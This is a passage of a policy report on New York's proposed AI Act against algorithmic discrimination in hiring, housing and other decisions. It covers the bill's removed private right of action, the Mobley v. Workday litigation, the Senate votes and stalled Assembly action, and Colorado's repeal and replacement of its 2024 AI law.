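### Private lawsuits that may survive

The amendment may not have ended private lawsuits entirely. Section 4 of both texts adds a clause to the Human Rights Law, New York's general anti-discrimination statute, that makes breaching the duty of reasonable care an unlawful discriminatory practice. Section 297(9) of the Human Rights Law lets people aggrieved by such practices sue. On a plain reading, the Buffalo applicant could still sue the employer for failing to take reasonable care if the program's bias kept her from getting the job.

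The employer would reply that the Senate clearly meant to stop such lawsuits when it deleted the private right of action, but the applicant seems to have the better argument. Section 114 does not give the attorney general the exclusive power that Pensyl had wanted. The Senate also updated the section numbers in section 4 when it amended the bill, so it probably kept the clause on purpose. Because section 106 is missing from the attorney general's list, the Human Rights Law looks like the main way to enforce the duty of reasonable care.

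Her case would still be harder than under the 2025 text. The presumption applies only to proceedings under section 114, so she would need enough facts of her own to survive a motion to dismiss. She could not sue just because the employer skipped a notice or an audit, though a missing audit would be useful evidence of carelessness.

Employees may have another route under Section 109, which allows an employee "harmed by a violation of this article" to seek the remedies in the state's whistleblower law. The section's heading suggests that the Senate meant to protect employees punished for reporting violations. But the text covers any violation, so it could also apply to an employee denied a promotion because of a biased program. It would not help tenants, borrowers or most job applicants.

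### Whether existing law is enough

The Business Council also argued that the bill would add costs without filling a gap in the law. It said state and federal laws already prohibit discrimination, whether a person or a program is responsible, and the attorney general already enforces those laws when companies use AI.

As evidence, the Business Council quoted the attorney general's office's testimony for the hearing. The office said it was monitoring companies' use of large language models in employment, health care, housing and education, and was "engaging in enforcement where necessary". The quoted passages support the first two steps of the argument, but they do not show that existing law covers every case, which the conclusion requires.

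Pena proposed that the attorney general first review existing law to see whether AI is creating "a real, measurable enforcement gap". Spyropoulos wanted a similar review, and money for the attorney general to test AI systems the way fair housing groups use secret shoppers. Gonzalez asked how that would have prevented cases such as Amazon's résumé tool, which excluded women from first-round interviews. Pairs of invented résumés might have exposed the tool, but only if the attorney general had decided to test Amazon.

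Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology replied that existing laws are hard to use because AI obscures how a company made a decision and who is responsible. Williams added that people cannot exercise their rights until they know a company used AI.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case, is a good test of both positions. According to an order of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Derek Mobley, who is over 40, had allegedly applied since 2017 for more than a hundred jobs at companies using Workday's hiring software and been rejected every time. He sued Workday in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. The judge dismissed his first complaint (Lada, Neal and colleagues, 2025, *Federal Court Allows Collective Action Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Hiring Bias*), but an amended version went ahead.

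*Mobley v. Workday* mostly supports the Business Council on whether existing law applies to AI. In March 2026, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the federal age discrimination law protects job applicants (HR Dive, 2026). In June, she allowed claims under California law because Workday designs and maintains its tools there. In July, she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her decision that applicants could sue over discriminatory impact under the federal age law (Law360, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*). These rulings undercut the claim that existing law requires proof of discriminatory intent, which Gonzalez's report attributes to the bill's supporters.

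But federal support for disparate impact claims is weakening. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* noted that President Trump issued an order against the approach in April 2025.

The case mostly supports Hall and Williams on proof. In May 2025, Judge Lin let Mobley represent other applicants aged 40 or over. The ruling came at a preliminary stage, with what Bloomberg Law's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) called a "low bar". More than 15,000 people have joined. To belong to the group, they must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them.

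On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarized the filings. Workday argues that "there is no evidence" its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of those who joined. It also says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If so, an applicant cannot tell from a rejection whether AI played a part. The data the plaintiffs obtained did not include age, so their expert did not analyze it.

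Judge Lin has not ruled on these arguments from Workday and will hear them on March 9, 2027. Employers typically ask a court to break up such a group after discovery, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and the court then examines the claims more strictly. The difficulty of seeing inside the software is only one reason the case has taken so long. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyers in Workday AI Bias Suit Defend Delays, Seek Co-Counsel* (2026) reported that Judge Lin had accused the plaintiffs' lawyers of unreasonable delays, which they disputed.

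The New York bill would supply some of the information Mobley's group lacks. Applicants would learn from the notice after each decision which employers had used a high-risk system, and they could use those notices as evidence in lawsuits under existing law, even without a private right of action in the bill. The bill would help less with the missing age data, because it does not require companies to record applicants' age, race or sex.

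The bill would also make it easier to hold software companies responsible. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that a court could decide only job by job whether it had acted as an employer's agent. Section 106 would give developers their own duty of reasonable care, whether or not they acted as anyone's agent.

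## What became of the bill and of Colorado's AI Act

The New York Senate passed the AI Act twice, both times late in the session, and the Assembly never voted on it. In 2025, Gonzalez promoted the bill as part of a package of AI legislation, saying, "We cannot wait for Washington to act" (New York State Senate, 2025). She amended the bill on June 9, and the Senate passed it 51 to 8 on June 12, according to FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems*.

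The bill then went to the Assembly's Committee on Ways and Means, which considers bills that affect the state's finances. The local news site QNS reported that year that the Assembly would have to take it up in a future session. On January 7, 2026, the bill formally died in the Assembly and returned to the Senate.

Gonzalez's committee kept the bill for the next four months, while she held the January hearing and wrote a report on it. The committee sent the bill to the Finance Committee on May 21, eight days after the report came out. She amended the bill on May 29. On June 3, the Senate moved it from Finance to the Rules Committee and then to the floor, passed it and delivered it to the Assembly.

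### The vote of June 3, 2026

The Senate voted 49 to 12 for the New York AI Act without debate, according to the New York State Senate's *The Stenographic Record* (2026). The bill came up soon after the chamber reconvened at 10:41 p.m.

FastDemocracy lists the result as 48 to 13. The difference is probably due to one Republican, Thomas O'Mara. The secretary did not name him among the opponents, but FastDemocracy does not list him among the supporters, so he seems to have changed his vote after the announcement.

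All the opponents were Republicans. According to FastDemocracy's lists, thirteen Republicans voted for the 2025 text, which let injured people sue, but only nine voted for the 2026 text, which removed that right. Pamela Helming, Jack Martins, Peter Oberacker and Anthony Palumbo switched from yes to no. If the amendment was meant to win Republican votes, it failed, although the Democratic majority did not need them. There was no debate, so the record doesn't show why the four senators switched. They may have disliked the new duty to review every decision, or Republican opinion on state AI laws may have hardened since 2025.

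Patrick Gallivan was one of the nine Republicans who voted for the AI Act. *Senator Gallivan's Votes for June 3 & 4, 2026* (Ranney, 2026) records that he opposed a bill on biometric data the same night because of its "excessive cost to business". If he had the same objection to the AI Act, it apparently wasn't strong enough for him to vote against it.

### The Assembly companion

Solages introduced A8884 on June 9, 2025, the day Gonzalez amended her own bill. The Assembly sent A8884 to its Committee on Science and Technology and two days later moved it to Ways and Means. BillTrack50's *NY A08884* shows it returning to Science and Technology on January 12, 2026. FastDemocracy's page for the Assembly bill omits that move and still listed it in Ways and Means in June. Neither tracker shows any later action, and FastDemocracy lists no votes on the bill.

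The bill did have support in the Assembly. BillTrack50 lists 22 sponsors, including one Republican, Mike Reilly. Steven Otis, who chairs the Science and Technology Committee, is not on the list, but he attended the January hearing and co-hosted an "AI Week" with Gonzalez and Solages in the spring. In the New York State Senate's (2026) release for that event, Solages praised the AI Act for regulating high-risk systems used in "decisions that impact the lives of New Yorkers".

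After Gonzalez amended the Senate bill on May 29, it no longer matched the Assembly's A8884, which still had the private right of action. The Assembly neither amended A8884 to match nor took up the Senate's bill directly.

### How Colorado replaced its law

Unlike New York's bill, Colorado's SB 24-205 became law. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. It was the first broad state law on AI discrimination in private decisions, and it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026.

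Polis signed Colorado's act with reservations. In his signing statement, he worried about its effect on the technology industry and about a patchwork of state rules, and he objected that it covered discriminatory results regardless of intent. He asked legislators to revise it before it took effect and said he would prefer a national approach. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in the spring of 2025, and in a special session that August they postponed the law to June 30, 2026.

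On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the ban might force AI models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on protected groups.

In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court to block the Colorado law, arguing that it violated the company's freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. It argued that the law denied people equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unequal results while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

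On April 27, the court paused the case at both sides' request, and Colorado's attorney general agreed not to enforce the law in the meantime. The order did not decide whether the law was constitutional. On May 14, Polis signed the 2026 Colorado law, SB 26-189, which repealed the 2024 law, so the law xAI had originally challenged no longer existed.

The lawsuit probably did not cause the repeal. Polis had asked for changes two years earlier, and legislators had already tried to rewrite the law once and delayed it once. The April 27 agreement even made repeal less urgent, since companies no longer faced enforcement on June 30. But the lawsuit and the executive order made it riskier to keep the old law, because the state would have had to defend it against the federal government.

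Compliance costs also mattered. Businesses had complained about them since 2024, and the replacement drops the most expensive duties. It has no general duty of care and does not require impact assessments. A company must tell people when an automated system materially influences a decision about them and explain an unfavorable result. People who receive an unfavorable result can then ask the company to correct wrong data and have a person reconsider the decision.

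### The four texts compared

| | New York, 2025 text | New York, 2026 text | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | AI is a substantial factor in a consequential decision, or materially affects rights or safety | Same | AI makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in one | An automated system materially influences a consequential decision |
| Duty of care | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
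| Audits or assessments | Independent audits, required before sale or use | Independent audits; ISO 42001 accepted | Yearly impact assessments by deployers | None |
| Notice | Five business days before use and within five days after the decision | At first contact and within ten days after the decision | Before the decision, with reasons after an unfavorable one | When the system is used, with an explanation after an unfavorable result |
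| Human review | Instead of AI, on request; on appeal | Of every decision; on appeal | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, after an unfavorable result |
| Enforcer | Attorney general and anyone harmed | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Private suits | Yes | Not under the bill itself, but possibly under the Human Rights Law | No | No |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $20,000 | $25,000 for developers, $10,000 for deployers | $20,000 | $20,000 |
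| Status | Passed the Senate; died in the Assembly | Passed the Senate; no Assembly vote | Repealed before it took effect | Due to take effect on January 1, 2027 |

The 2026 New York text is stricter than either Colorado law, even without private lawsuits. Colorado's 2024 law let a company assess its own systems, while New York would normally require an outside auditor. The 2024 law also exempted many businesses with fewer than fifty employees from the risk program and impact assessments. A dentist with four employees who bought a résumé program would usually have qualified for that exemption, but would have to follow nearly all of New York's rules.

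The two states also used the rebuttable presumption in opposite ways. In Colorado, a company that carried out the law's specific duties could ask a court to presume that it had taken reasonable care, which gave companies a good reason to do the paperwork. In New York, the presumption would work against a company when it asked a court to dismiss a case.

Like Colorado's law, the New York bill creates liability for unequal results and makes an exception for efforts to increase diversity. The Justice Department attacked both features in Colorado, and the federal government could make much the same argument against the New York bill if it were enacted. The April 27 order gives little indication of how a court would rule.

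### New York's own version of the Colorado law

Another New York bill, the New York artificial intelligence consumer protection act (A768 in the Assembly and S1962 in the Senate), was closer to Colorado's 2024 law. It would leave enforcement to the attorney general. Its definition of a consequential decision, as published by the New York State Senate, uses Colorado's categories: education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services.

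That list includes government services, which Gonzalez removed from her own bill in 2025. But A768 protects consumers, whom it defines as residents of New York, while the AI Act covers anyone subject to a consequential decision by a company it regulates. If a woman in New Jersey applied for a job in Manhattan and the employer's program ranked her, the AI Act would give her a notice and an appeal, while A768 would probably give her neither.

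LegiScan's *New York Legislature* lists S1169 and A768 among the state's most closely followed bills. Neither became law, so a milder approach based on Colorado's was not enough to pass a bill. The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed no enacted AI laws under civil liberties and consumer protection in a June 2026 tracker covering five states, including New York and California.

### Why the Assembly did not act

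The Assembly's leaders have not publicly explained why they did not bring the bill to a vote, so the possible reasons are inferences. Some fit the evidence better than others.

Lack of time is the simplest explanation. Legislators finished the budget late and adjourned in the first week of June, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026). The state constitution normally requires a bill to be in final printed form for three legislative days before a vote, so the Assembly had very little time to amend A8884 to match the Senate's text.

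But the Assembly could move quickly. It passed a bill on AI in news publishing on June 5, the day after the Senate did, according to FastDemocracy's *Enacts the New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act*. Gonzalez was also partly responsible for the shortage of time, since the AI Act spent more than four months in the committee she chairs. And the shortage doesn't explain why the Assembly left A8884 in committee all spring, when it could have passed the 2025 text itself.

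Industry opposition probably mattered more. The Business Council of New York State and other business groups had objected strongly to private lawsuits, and Gonzalez removed that provision from the bill only five days before the Senate voted. Assembly members who had worried about the lawsuits would have had little time to study the new text or learn whether business groups still objected.

Even so, bills can pass in Albany despite business opposition. The One Fair Price Act, on surveillance pricing, passed the Senate 39 to 21, a much narrower margin than the AI Act's, and the Assembly 100 to 42, according to O'Donnell Solutions. Attorney General Letitia James made it a major priority, and a coalition that included the AFL-CIO, several other unions and AARP lobbied for it. Unions and civil liberties groups also backed strong rules on AI decisions, but James's office had told the January hearing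 that it was already enforcing existing law, which may have made the AI Act seem less urgent.

The cost of complying may also have worried Assembly members. Gonzalez added the duty to review every decision four months after the hearing, so business witnesses could not respond to it there.

Federal pressure is a weaker explanation. New York amended its RAISE Act on frontier AI models in March 2026, after Trump's executive order, and passed several more AI bills in June, so its legislators were clearly still willing to regulate AI. But federal pressure especially targeted discrimination laws, and Colorado had replaced its own less than three weeks before the New York Senate voted. That could have made Assembly leaders more cautious about this bill.

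Governor Kathy Hochul never had to decide whether to sign the bill. She had signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amend it, so Assembly leaders might have expected her to demand changes to the AI Act too. That is not evidence that she opposed the bill.

### The AI bills that did pass

The Senate voted 60 to 0 to ban AI companions from using features considered unsafe for minors, according to the New York State Senate (2026). It also passed a bill that would require providers of AI image, audio and video tools to attach data about where the content came from. According to MultiState, the subjects of the session's AI measures included companion chatbots, AI-generated content, surveillance pricing and AI's effect on employment.

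MultiState described this as a shift from regulating AI developers to regulating how companies use AI, but that doesn't explain why the AI Act failed, since most of its duties also concern how companies use AI. Scope is probably the more important difference. A bill on chatbots for children affects a few kinds of companies and addresses a danger that is easy to describe. The AI Act would cover employers, landlords, banks, hospitals and insurers, many of which have their own lobbyists in Albany.

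### What happens in 2027

LegiScan lists the 2025–2026 legislature as "Adjourned Sine Die", meaning it finished without setting a date to meet again. Unless legislators return for a special session, S1169 and A8884 will both expire at the end of December 2026. The Senate's two votes will not carry over to the next legislature.

To revive the proposal, a legislator would have to introduce a new bill with a new number, and both houses would have to pass it. The sponsors would also have to decide whether to restore private lawsuits.
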